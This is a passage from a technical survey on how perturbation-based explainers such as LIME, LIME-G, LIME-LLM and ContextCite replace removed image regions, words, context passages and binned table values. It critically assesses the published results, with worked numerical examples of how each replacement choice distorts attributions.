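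Sokol and Flach use this point to criticise a well-known demonstration of LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Sokol and Flach object that replacing snow with its mean colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the explainer would probably miss the snow's effect. Their objection is a good reason to distrust an explanation that assigns snow no importance, but a weaker reason to distrust one that highlights snow, because the poor replacement should have made the effect harder to detect.

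### One colour for every region

Painting all removed regions in one colour hides the borders between them, whereas a mosaic leaves those borders visible. The attribution then measures how the output would change if someone covered the region with, say, a piece of black card. This is useful only if black card is neutral to the model.

A replacement colour can fail to be neutral in several ways. A blue patch may suggest sky or water. A region that already has the replacement colour is assigned no importance, so always using black moves the problem from uniform skies to black regions. The outline of a patch can also reveal what it covers. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple colouring rules on a photograph of a sticking plaster, including black and the averages or medians of the region, its neighbours, the whole image and the image's border. None of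 the eight explanations ranked the plaster first, although the classifier's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. This is a single image chosen to make the point, but it shows that none of these rules works for every image.

Grey patches can affect a prediction more than the loss of the content they cover. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) describe a classifier that recognizes a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, while greying out regions of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. The surrogate has no feature for sharp-edged grey patches, so it spuriously attributes their effect to the image regions.

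### How convolutional networks and vision transformers react to masks

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and named it missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an explainer can drop the tokens of removed squares instead of painting over those squares. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

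Jain and colleagues removed squares from images in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. They blacked out the squares for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer. The ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original class. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class. In one example, the ResNet classified three masked photographs of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling, while the transformer classified two as a flatworm and one as a sea slug.

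LIME's masks usually remove about half of the image, well above the threshold of a quarter, so nearly all of its queries to the ResNet would return predictions that no longer concern the photograph.

Jain and colleagues also found the effect when they filled the removed regions with the dataset's average colour or random colours, when the regions were irregular, and in other convolutional networks, including Inception v3. The effect was smaller with very large squares. Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet even with blacked-out squares, though dropping tokens worked better still.

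To see how the bias affects explanations, they ran LIME with 1,000 masks per photograph and each of eight fill colours: black, white and the six other colours made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full. They then compared the top-ranked squares for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the lists for two colours agreed little more than two random lists would. This is compatible with the nearly identical curves that Sokol and Flach found for different colours, because two colours can lower the probability by the same amount on average and still lead the surrogate to credit different regions. For the transformer with dropped tokens, the lists agreed perfectly because the calculation uses no fill colour, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanations are correct.

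Their other test removed the top-ranked squares and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For each model, they ranked the squares in four ways: by its own LIME explanations, by those of a second copy of the model trained from a different random start, by those of the other architecture, and at random. On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the prediction at roughly the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanations worked best, the second copy's came next, and the other two rankings had little effect. The test blacks out squares, and the ResNet's reaction to black squares can hide real differences between rankings, so its result doesn't prove that LIME's explanations of it are worthless. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against LIME here, because it doesn't depend on further masking.

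Jain and colleagues also retrained both models on images with half the squares removed. The retrained ResNet changed its prediction less readily, and its own LIME explanations now beat the other three. The transformer behaved much as before. Retraining suits a developer who is prepared to deploy the retrained network, because the explanations describe that network and not the original. Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, whereas someone explaining a black-box model can only send it whole images.

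The regions also determine the shapes of the patches, so they matter even with the colour fixed. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) always painted the patches black and varied only how they divided scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The rankings from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.43 with Quickshift, LIME's usual software for grouping similar pixels, 0.79 with SLIC, another program of this type, 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid. The surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.39, 0.22, 0.56 and 0.51 respectively. Some of the gain in stability probably comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. When they kept the text boxes and cut the rest of the page into an ever finer grid, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.62. Still, the better regions exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes printed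 on the documents, a shortcut that the pixel-based regions often obscured.

### Blur and other partial changes

Blur avoids hard-edged patches of a foreign colour. It removes a region's fine detail but keeps its coarse shapes, so the attribution measures how much the model needs the detail, which is often surprisingly little. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, and the classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 0.32. With blur as the replacement, Kernel SHAP would treat 0.32 as the output for the empty mask and credit none of it to any region.

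Jain and colleagues found that blur reduces missingness bias in the ResNet but doesn't eliminate it. They could still roughly make out the class of fully blurred photographs by eye, so blur disturbs the model less than a flat colour partly because it removes less information.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, extend the idea to other distortions found in real photographs. They argue that an explainer should ideally replace a region with a sample from the distribution of real images. Nobody has access to that distribution, so they approximate it by adding noise to the region, blurring it or changing its contrast. A zero in the mask then means that the region is distorted rather than removed. If the model recognizes a dog's head equally well with and without noise, the head gets an attribution near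 zero.

They first tested the principle on the half-moons data, where they could sample from the true distribution. As their samples came closer to that distribution, the surrogate came closer to one fitted on true samples, a result they concede may seem somewhat trivial. For photographs, they used a vision transformer and TID2008, a set of 25 images with distorted versions at four strengths, and measured the distance between the explanations of a clean image and its distorted version. With LIME's usual cosine weights, matching the replacement to the distortion (blurring regions to explain blurred photographs, for instance) gave distances equal to or smaller than default LIME's.

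They also weighted the samples by MS-SSIM, a perceptual distance that estimates how different two images look to a person, instead of by the cosine kernel, which only counts removed regions. This brought the explanations of clean and distorted images closer on average for every type of distortion and replacement, but matching the replacement to the distortion no longer helped consistently. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, had found the same benefit on 70 ImageNet photographs and their distorted versions. The average distance between explanations was 1,181 with cosine weights, 739 with MS-SSIM and 756 with another perceptual measure.

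These results are weaker than they look. The distance is a sum of squared differences between attributions, so it shrinks whenever the attributions themselves shrink. Reducing every attribution by 21 per cent would lower the distance from 1,181 to 739. This is quite possible, because mild distortions change the model's output less than painting does, and low weights let the ridge penalty pull coefficients towards zero. Even a real gain in stability wouldn't establish faithfulness, since an explainer that highlighted the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable whatever the model relied on.

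### Painting in plausible content

A removed part of an image can be replaced with what might have been behind it. An inpainter, a neural network that fills a hole in an image to match its surroundings, does this automatically. Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter called DeepFill to LIME, left the rest of the procedure unchanged, and named the result LIME-G. The attribution now measures what a region adds beyond what the inpainter fills in from the rest of the image.

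Agarwal and Nguyen tested four ways of removing an object by cutting the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filling the hole. A classifier that named the right class for 92.3 per cent of the originals still did so for 26.4 per cent after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, 8.9 per cent after inpainting and 4.4 per cent after filling with random noise. They describe blurred and greyed-out objects as three times more recognizable than inpainted ones. That ratio is right for blur, but for grey it is 1.5. Noise lowered accuracy the most, yet it leaves the bird's silhouette visible, so low accuracy alone can't distinguish a clean removal from a fill that disrupts the classifier.

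The next table compares LIME and LIME-G on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, with a separate ResNet-50 for each dataset. The localization error is the share of photographs in which the highlighted area fails to match a box that people drew around the object. The deletion score measures how much class probability remains as the highest-ranked pixels are blanked out. Lower is better for both. The last two rows give the rank correlation between heatmaps from different random seeds, with 500 masks per run, where higher is better.

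| Measure | ImageNet: LIME | ImageNet: LIME-G | Places365: LIME | Places365: LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization error | 28.1% | 26.6% | – | – |
| Deletion score | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| Seed agreement, 50 regions | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Seed agreement, 150 regions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gain in localization is 30 photographs out of 2,000, and using the whole image as the box gives an error of only about 39 per cent. The measure also assumes that the model relies on the object, which is one of the things an explanation should test. The two methods scored about the same on a third accuracy measure. The gain in stability is much larger, and Agarwal and Nguyen can explain it. In 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out samples, about 20.5 per cent of the top predictions fell into three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. The class being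 explained often had a probability near zero whatever the mask removed, so the surrogate had almost no variation to fit and its ranking depended on the random draw. The predictions for LIME-G's samples were spread almost evenly over the classes. In a photograph of a kuvasz, a white sheepdog, the probability stayed high until the mask removed the dog's eye, and LIME-G highlighted the eye with every seed.

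LIME-G was less stable than LIME on some photographs. For each of three stability measures, Agarwal and Nguyen listed the 100 photographs where LIME-G had the largest advantage and the 100 where LIME did, then looked at the photographs that made the list on all three measures. Those where LIME-G was more stable were mostly scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while those where LIME was more stable were mostly birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples they show of the second group, the class probability of the inpainted samples stayed high, rather than near zero, whichever regions the mask removed, so the surrogate again had little variation to fit.

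Another of their experiments, on 50 photographs of birds, suggests why. DeepFill replaced a whole bird with believable background, but when they hid the background and kept the bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the surroundings. LIME's masks usually leave parts of a medium-sized bird visible, and an inpainter can use those parts to complete the bird. A low attribution for the wing then correctly reflects how little the wing adds to the rest of the bird, but it misleads a user who wants to know whether the model looks at wings. As with a uniform sky filled with mean colour, the replacement has restored what the mask removed.

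Lindl and colleagues found that inpainters can rebuild a removed object from very small remnants. Software that divides an image into regions tends to leave a thin rim of an object outside the object's region. Their method, LILI, uses a newer inpainter called LaMa, which rebuilt three rose hips from such rims in one photograph. Widening the hole by 8 pixels on all sides made LaMa fill it with background instead, and the class probability dropped. However, the wider hole also removes a strip of the neighbouring regions, so part of their contribution is attributed to the wrong region.

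They also measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network computes from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For 10,000 real photographs and five altered versions of each, the distance was 30.5 for LIME's mean colour, 56.5 for LIME-G and 6.7 for LILI. By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than flat patches, which is evidence against realism as the explanation for LIME-G's better stability. A low distance also doesn't guarantee a good replacement, because an inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would get the best score without removing anything.

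Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in many steps, produce better fills than LaMa, but Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa because it requires less computation. Agarwal and Nguyen report that DeepFill takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, so filling LIME's usual 1,000 images takes more than three minutes, and diffusion models are slower than feed-forward inpainters such as LaMa. Lindl and colleagues describe a diffusion-based method by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues for drone photographs in ecological monitoring. It outlines objects with a segmentation model and uses Stable Diffusion to replace or remove either the objects or the background, but the computation required limits how far it can scale. Diffusion models also start from random noise, so the same mask can produce a different picture on each run. A good estimate of the explained model's average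 output for each mask therefore requires several fills.

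## How should a text be rebuilt after words are removed?

An explainer can delete a word and close the gap, as in the five-word review. It can also replace the word with a mask token, a special symbol in the classifier's vocabulary, or with another word from a language model, which is called infilling. In free paraphrase, a language model rewrites the whole sentence, and the explainer then checks which of the original words remain. The table applies each rule to "The food was not good", showing the mask token as a blank.

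| Rule | "not" removed | "good" removed | Grammar | Length | Word order | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The food was good | The food was not | Often breaks | Shorter | Same | Can turn curt |
| Mask token | The food was ____ good | The food was not ____ | Has a gap | Same | Same | Mostly the same |
| Infilling | The food was very good | The food was not bad | Intact | About the same | Same | Depends on the new word |
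| Free paraphrase | We had such good food | Dinner was not worth the money | Intact but restructured | Can change | Can change | Can change |

How the text is rebuilt affects the explanation of even a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for a sentence with a favourable adjective, 0.1 for one with an unfavourable adjective and 0.5 for one with neither. Putting "not" directly before the adjective swaps 0.9 and 0.1, so the classifier returns 0.1 for "The food was not good". Suppose also that only "not" and "good" can be removed, and that all four possible masks have equal weight.

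| Replacements for "not" and "good" | Nothing removed | "not" removed | "good" removed | Both removed | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−0.4, 0) |
| "very" and "tasty" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | (−0.8, 0) |
| "very" and "bad" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0, 0) |

"Good" gets zero in every row. When removed words are deleted, "good" lowers the output by 0.4 if "not" precedes it and raises it by 0.4 if "not" is gone, so the two effects cancel. Replacing "good" with "tasty" changes nothing because both words affect the output in the same way. With "bad" as the replacement, the effects of both "not" and "good" cancel, and the user gets an explanation in which no word matters. Treating "not good" as a single unit would avoid this, because deleting the phrase raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5, so the phrase gets −0.4.

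An infiller also generates words that fit the remaining text. After "The food was not", "good" is a likely next word, so the language model can restore exactly what the mask removed, as the inpainter did with half-hidden birds.

Free paraphrase can pair one mask with inputs that the classifier treats differently, as can choosing an age band at random. For example, "Good food, and not expensive" contains both "not" and "good", so a list of surviving words doesn't distinguish it from the original complaint.

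### Five ways to remove a token

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five replacements for removed tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models, on SST-2, where the task is to label snippets of film reviews as positive or negative, and on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They applied all five replacements to the same gaps, so differences in accuracy come from the replacement.

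Deletion and the mask token were two of the five methods. The third replaced the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, with zeros. The fourth left the token in place but changed the attention mask to stop the rest of the network from using it. The fifth filled the gaps with words from a language model such as BERT and averaged the classifier's predictions over many fillings.

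The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the next-best replacement by up to 5.5 percentage points. On SST-2, deletion trailed the attention mask by up to 4.7 points with RoBERTa, and zero embeddings trailed the mask token by up to 10.5 points with BERT. Infilling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best replacement.

BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict words hidden behind mask tokens, which probably makes the mask token a better replacement for removed words in these models. But a classifier that only counts words from a fixed list would ignore the mask token, so masking a word would have the same effect as deleting it. Setting the attention mask, like dropping a vision transformer's tokens, requires access to the network's internals.

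Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are further off-distribution. If the infiller drew from the true distribution of texts and the classifier's probabilities were correct, averaging those probabilities over the fillings would give the best prediction that the remaining words allow. Infilling's poor result therefore suggests a problem with this infiller, or with the classifier's probabilities on the texts it produces, rather than with infilling in general.

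Hase and colleagues object to off-distribution inputs because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in training, so the output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. If that output is 0.3 in one training run and 0.7 in another, a word that scores 0.4 in both runs gets an attribution of 0.1 in the first and −0.3 in the second. Other researchers had argued that one can't tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the tokens changed the prediction.

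To address this, they also train the classifier on masked texts, adding for every training text a copy that keeps only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens and has the original label. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked SNLI texts and almost erased the differences between replacements, though they left infilling out of this test because it required too much computation. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

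The training also changes what an attribution means. A copy of "The food was not good" with "not" removed keeps the label "negative", so the classifier learns to predict the full text's label from the remaining words. A word's attribution then describes how much it helps that prediction. As with the retrained image classifiers, the explanation is useful only to someone who deploys the retrained model.

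Retraining also lowered the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the tokens that a random search picked as most important lowered the standard model's confidence by 56 points, but the retrained model's by only 32. Hase and colleagues argue that off-distribution inputs make it easier to find tokens whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme, so part of the apparent importance in the standard model came from the masking.

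LIME did poorly in one test even when it used the attention mask to hide removed tokens. The task was to find a few tokens that keep the model's confidence high on their own. Random search, with about as many queries as LIME, did better in nine of ten comparisons. A LIME coefficient averages a word's effect over many masked versions of the text, so the words with the largest coefficients don't necessarily form the best small set.

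### Rewriting the text with a language model

Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, use free paraphrase. They object that LIME creates neighbours only by deleting words from the original sentence, so the neighbours may be incoherent, miss the decision boundary or all fall into one class. Their language model writes new sentences, guided by the classifier's outputs, until the neighbourhood contains every class involved. These sentences can use words that aren't in the original. The method also returns the edits that would most affect the prediction, which deletion alone can't provide.

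Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, argue that a paraphrase changes syntax, vocabulary and tone at once, so a linear surrogate can't separate their effects. They therefore go back to masks, and for each mask the language model writes one text that fills the masked slots and keeps the other words verbatim and in place. This rules out sentences like "Good food, and not expensive".

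Each explanation uses 20 such texts. Ten are neutral infills, in which the language model must choose words that preserve the predicted label. The other ten are boundary infills, in which it must choose words that push the prediction towards another label, and the prompt forbids synonyms for important masked words. Boundary infills more often mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Each text's weight is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings.

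Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers' predictions on 150 correctly classified texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They took positive and negative reviews from SST-2, only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. They scored the explanations against human rationales, the words that annotators marked as reasons for the label. The score, ROC-AUC, measures how well an explanation ranks those words above the others, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

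| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The baseline scores give reason to doubt Mihaila and colleagues' conclusion that controlled infilling maps the classifier's boundary better than either deletion or free paraphrase. The team attributes LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA to broken sentences that carry no signal, but without a signal the score would be about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that LIME's word rankings were quite informative but in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Partition SHAP, which the team also describes as deleting tokens, scored 0.544 on CoLA, so deletion alone can't explain LIME's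 low score.

One possible cause is a reversed sign. The LIME package explains class 1 by default, which in the usual numbering is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. If the default was left in place, attributions would have the wrong sign for all the CoLA and HateXplain texts and for the negative half of SST-2. That would produce the pattern in the table, with low scores on CoLA and HateXplain and a score near 0.5 on SST-2. This is a conjecture, but until someone checks it, the claimed improvement of 135 per cent over LIME on CoLA deserves little weight. LLiMe extends LIME and also scored below 0.5 on all three datasets, so the same error could have affected it.

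A further problem with LLiMe's score on HateXplain is that the method produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases. LLiMe's conference version, *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), had performed well against competitors on tests that remove words and query the classifier again, rather than compare explanations with human rationales.

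Agreement with human rationales doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. A language model that underlined the sentiment words in a review without querying the classifier could score well. Mihaila and colleagues provide evidence of this. When they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the important words in CoLA, it recovered 92 per cent of the words in the reference rationales, and 85 per cent of the words it marked were correct. In their main text, they describe the test rationales for SST-2 and CoLA as independent human labels, but in their appendix they describe two people verifying rationales that a language model had generated. If the appendix is right, a language model helped to write both the neighbourhoods and the reference rationales.

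The coefficients also depend on the generator. Suppose "good" is masked in "The food was not good". A neutral infill must keep the review negative, as in "The food was not tasty", which the invented classifier scores at 0.1. A boundary infill must make the review positive, as in "The food was not bad", which it scores at 0.9. The mask is the same in both cases, so the apparent effect of "good" depends on the instruction given to the language model.

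The way the method chooses masks can make this worse. Suppose the ten boundary masks for a positive review all remove "brilliant", the ten neutral masks all keep it, and the two sets remove every other word equally often. If the classifier returns 0.1 for the boundary texts and 0.9 for the neutral ones, the surrogate gives "brilliant" a coefficient of 0.8 and every other word zero. This happens even if "brilliant" has no effect on the classifier and the scores depend only on gloomy words that the generator put into the other gaps. Because the method chooses masks based on which words already seemed important, the explanation can appear to confirm that initial guess.

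Changing the model that generates the texts has this kind of effect. On SST-2, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts and 0.578 when GPT-4.1 did, with the same classifier and reviews. That difference of 0.103 is much larger than LIME-LLM's lead of 0.016 over integrated gradients, and that lead rests on only 50 reviews.

LIME-LLM's design does save work compared with LLiMe. It needed one language model call per explanation and finished all 150 in under an hour, while LLiMe made 3,550 calls and took 11 hours.

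### Removing passages from a language model's context

The same loop can explain generated text. A language model often answers a question using documents supplied as context, and a user may want to know which passages led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of the context as a unit and looks for the passages that caused the answer, which may differ from those that support it. If the model gives a wrong answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the answer but does not support it.

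The procedure starts from a finished answer. ContextCite draws masks in which each sentence stays with probability one half, deletes the other sentences, and asks how probable the original answer is given the shortened context. The model doesn't write a new answer. One pass through the network gives the probability of each token in the old one, and their product $p(z)$ is the output that the surrogate has to match:

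$$\log\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)}\approx b+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

The logit on the left-hand side can take any value, so it suits a linear function better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. When $p(z)$ is small, as it usually is for a long answer, adding 3 to the logit multiplies the probability by about 20. ContextCite fits the coefficients $w_j$ with the Lasso and uses them as attributions.

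The Lasso is essential because there are so few masks. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 32 masks over 98 sentences to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but the Lasso can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Two mattered in this example, and the researchers report that answers usually depend on a handful of sentences.

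ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, in tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summary dataset. One of the two measures was the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's real probabilities on new random masks. This measure tests fidelity on texts made by the same kind of deletion as those used to fit the surrogate.

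Deleting whole sentences leaves the others grammatical, but it can break the links between them. If the sentence that introduces a scientist is deleted, "she" in the next one may seem to refer to someone else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that deletion is a design choice and that a placeholder would also work. When ContextCite explains a single statement from the middle of an answer, the earlier part of the answer stays in the input and can supply a fact whose source the mask has removed.

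ContextCite also has no closeness weight, so a coefficient describes a sentence's effect when about half of the context is missing, much as with LIME's images. This affects the scores of passages that repeat each other. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the surrogate's target is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both passages zero because the other always remains. Random masks give each $\tfrac12[(1-1)+(1-0)]=0.5$ before the Lasso shrinks it. With $n$ copies, each gets $1/2^{n-1}$, so the coefficients of four copies add up to only 0.5.

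Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that explanations based on removing text give too much credit to repeated passages. In this simple case the total credit falls as the number of copies grows, so their claim doesn't hold in general. They propose scoring a passage by the information it adds about the output once the rest of the context is known. In their motivating example, two people give the same directions, and the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But the formula treats both alike, and they prove that exact duplicates each score zero, so a user who asks where the answer came from would get neither source.

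Most of ContextCite's successors are designed to use less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up a different method, leave-one-out, partly by running the removals on a smaller model, whose attributions are less faithful to the original model. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) drops the surrogate and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces an agent's outputs back through long conversations, each use of ContextCite takes 64 passes through the network, compared with one for attention-based scoring. Applying ContextCite recursively, from an output to its sources and then to their sources, improved its results on every measure.

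Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit one surrogate for the whole model instead of one for each answer. A language model has many attention heads, which determine how strongly a new token draws on earlier ones. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head from random deletions on a set of training examples. To explain a new answer, it sums the heads' attention to each passage, weighted by their coefficients, without further deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete passages for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. It can also trace an answer to the intermediate reasoning that the model wrote before it. However, it requires the attention weights, and because its coefficients are trained to predict the effects of deletion, its scores depend on the choice to delete passages rather than replace them with other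 text.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that surrogates offer no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. They estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of evaluations that depends on the desired precision, not the prompt's length. They remove tokens gradually by giving each one a removal weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and every attention head multiplies the token's contribution by $1-w$ before normalizing. Setting $w=1$ is equivalent to deleting the token while the others keep their original positions. The method extrapolates to full removal from the model's behaviour near $w=0$.

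The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough to these weights, a property that Liaw and colleagues call stability. No text corresponds to a half-removed token, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to define one and that some definitions will lack stability. In what they call a proof of concept, they used a language model with about a billion parameters and 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. They computed the exact effect of removing that passage and used the new method for the other 11.

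## What if many inputs fit the same description?

When an explainer masks a text or an image, the inverse mapping $h$ copies the kept units from the stored original and only has to generate replacements for the removed ones. LIME's default for tables instead reduces each number to a bin, a range of values such as ages 30 to 50, and then draws a new number for every column, including the columns that the mask keeps.

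### How LIME rebuilds a row

Sokol and colleagues illustrate the binning with an instance whose two features have the values (4, 2). The first feature has three bins, with edges at 2 and 7, and the second has two bins that meet at 0. The documentation of LIME lists a function called *discretize* for the step from numbers to bins and one called *undiscretize* for the way back. The whole path runs as follows:

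1. *Discretize* turns the instance into bin numbers. Here 4 falls in the middle bin of the first feature and 2 in the upper bin of the second.
2. The sampler draws a bin for each column, in proportion to the bin's share of the training data. It draws one bin number per column because separate yes-or-no entries for each bin could put a row in two bins at once.
3. LIME compares the drawn bins with the instance's bins. The mask has a one where they match and a zero where they differ.
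4. *Undiscretize* draws a number from inside each chosen bin.
5. The black-box model receives the numbers, and the surrogate receives the mask.

The fourth step treats kept and removed features alike, so the mask (1,1) could produce the row (2.3, 9) or (6.8, 0.4). The sample also contains the unaltered instance, but one row in 5,000 hardly affects the fit. The explanation therefore describes the box formed by the instance's bins, and any two instances in the same box get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

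Sokol and colleagues describe this binning as one-to-one, which Sokol and Flach later corrected, and also treat categorical columns as invertible. These columns are invertible only if the description records the category itself, but LIME's final description records whether a row has the same category as the instance. If the instance is red, a zero (no match) could mean blue or green.

### A threshold inside a bin

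Suppose a black-box model has one feature, $x_1$, which ranges from 0 to 10, and returns 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 6 and 0 otherwise. The bins are 0 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 10. Assume the three bins are equally likely and values are spread evenly within each.

For an instance in the middle bin, a one in the mask stands for any value from 2 to 7. A fifth of those values exceed 6, so the average output is $F(1)=0.2$. A zero stands for either outer bin. The model returns 0 throughout the lower bin and 1 throughout the upper one, so $F(0)=0.5$. With a single feature, the surrogate passes through both averages regardless of the weights, so its coefficient is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$.

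An instance with $x_1=4$ and an instance with $x_1=6.5$ both get an attribution of −0.3 for $x_1$, although the model returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second explanation is badly misleading because $x_1$ is the only reason for the output of 1, yet its attribution is negative.

The coefficient also averages two differences with opposite signs. The average output in the middle bin is 0.2 higher than in the lower bin and 0.8 lower than in the upper bin. The coefficient is −0.3 because the sampler draws the two outer bins equally often. If it drew the lower bin nine times as often as the upper bin, $F(0)$ would fall to 0.1 and the coefficient would become +0.1, with the same model and the same bins.

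Sokol and Flach show that someone can manipulate an explanation in this way. They derive the least-squares coefficients for two binned features, which depend on the number of sampled rows in each combination of bins and the average output there. Moving or adding rows can therefore change the explanation while the bins stay fixed. They also claim that rows sharing neither bin with the instance affect only the intercept, but this is wrong for a surrogate with an intercept, since $F(0,0)$ appears in both coefficients of the product example. One of their remedies is to explicitly limit the range of alternatives. Comparing ages 30 to 50 with ages 50 to 60 answers a clearer question than comparing them with every other age.

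LIME concentrates its draws around a bin's average, whereas the example spreads them evenly. Sokol and colleagues describe a normal distribution fitted to the training values in the bin and clipped at the bin's edges, and LIME's *Releases* page records a change to a truncated normal. If the example's training values were evenly spread from 2 to 7, a truncated normal with the same mean and standard deviation would exceed 6 about 12 per cent of the time, which would change the coefficient from −0.3 to −0.38. If they clustered around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient would be about −0.49, even though the model would return the same output for each input.

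### Sampling first and describing afterwards

For tables, both papers suggest drawing complete rows first and describing them afterwards, which avoids the inverse. This removes the random draw inside the bins. The rows are still a random sample, so only a fixed random seed guarantees the same explanation twice, as Sokol and colleagues note.

The explainer now has to choose how far from the instance to sample. The next table applies several choices to the threshold example. "Within 1" means the sampled rows are spread evenly over values up to 1 away from the instance. The table's last row moves the upper bin edge from 7 to 6.

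| How the explainer gets its rows | Coefficient for $x_1=4$ | Coefficient for $x_1=6.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from equally likely bins | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Samples within 1 of the instance | Undefined | −0.33 |
| Samples within 4 of the instance | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| Draws from equally likely bins, edge at 6 | −0.50 | +1.00 |

Sampling within 1 of the value 4 gives only rows between 3 and 5. These all fall in the middle bin, so the mask never contains a zero and the regression has no rows outside the bin to compare with those inside it. Sampling masks directly avoids this problem because it switches each feature off in part of the sample. A wider range also solves it, but then the explanation covers values further from the instance.

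Sampling first does distinguish the two instances, but only moving the bin's edge corrects the negative sign for 6.5. The bin from 2 to 7 contains values on both sides of the model's threshold, so a description based on it can't express a rule that separates 5.9 from 6.1.

### Bins learned by decision trees

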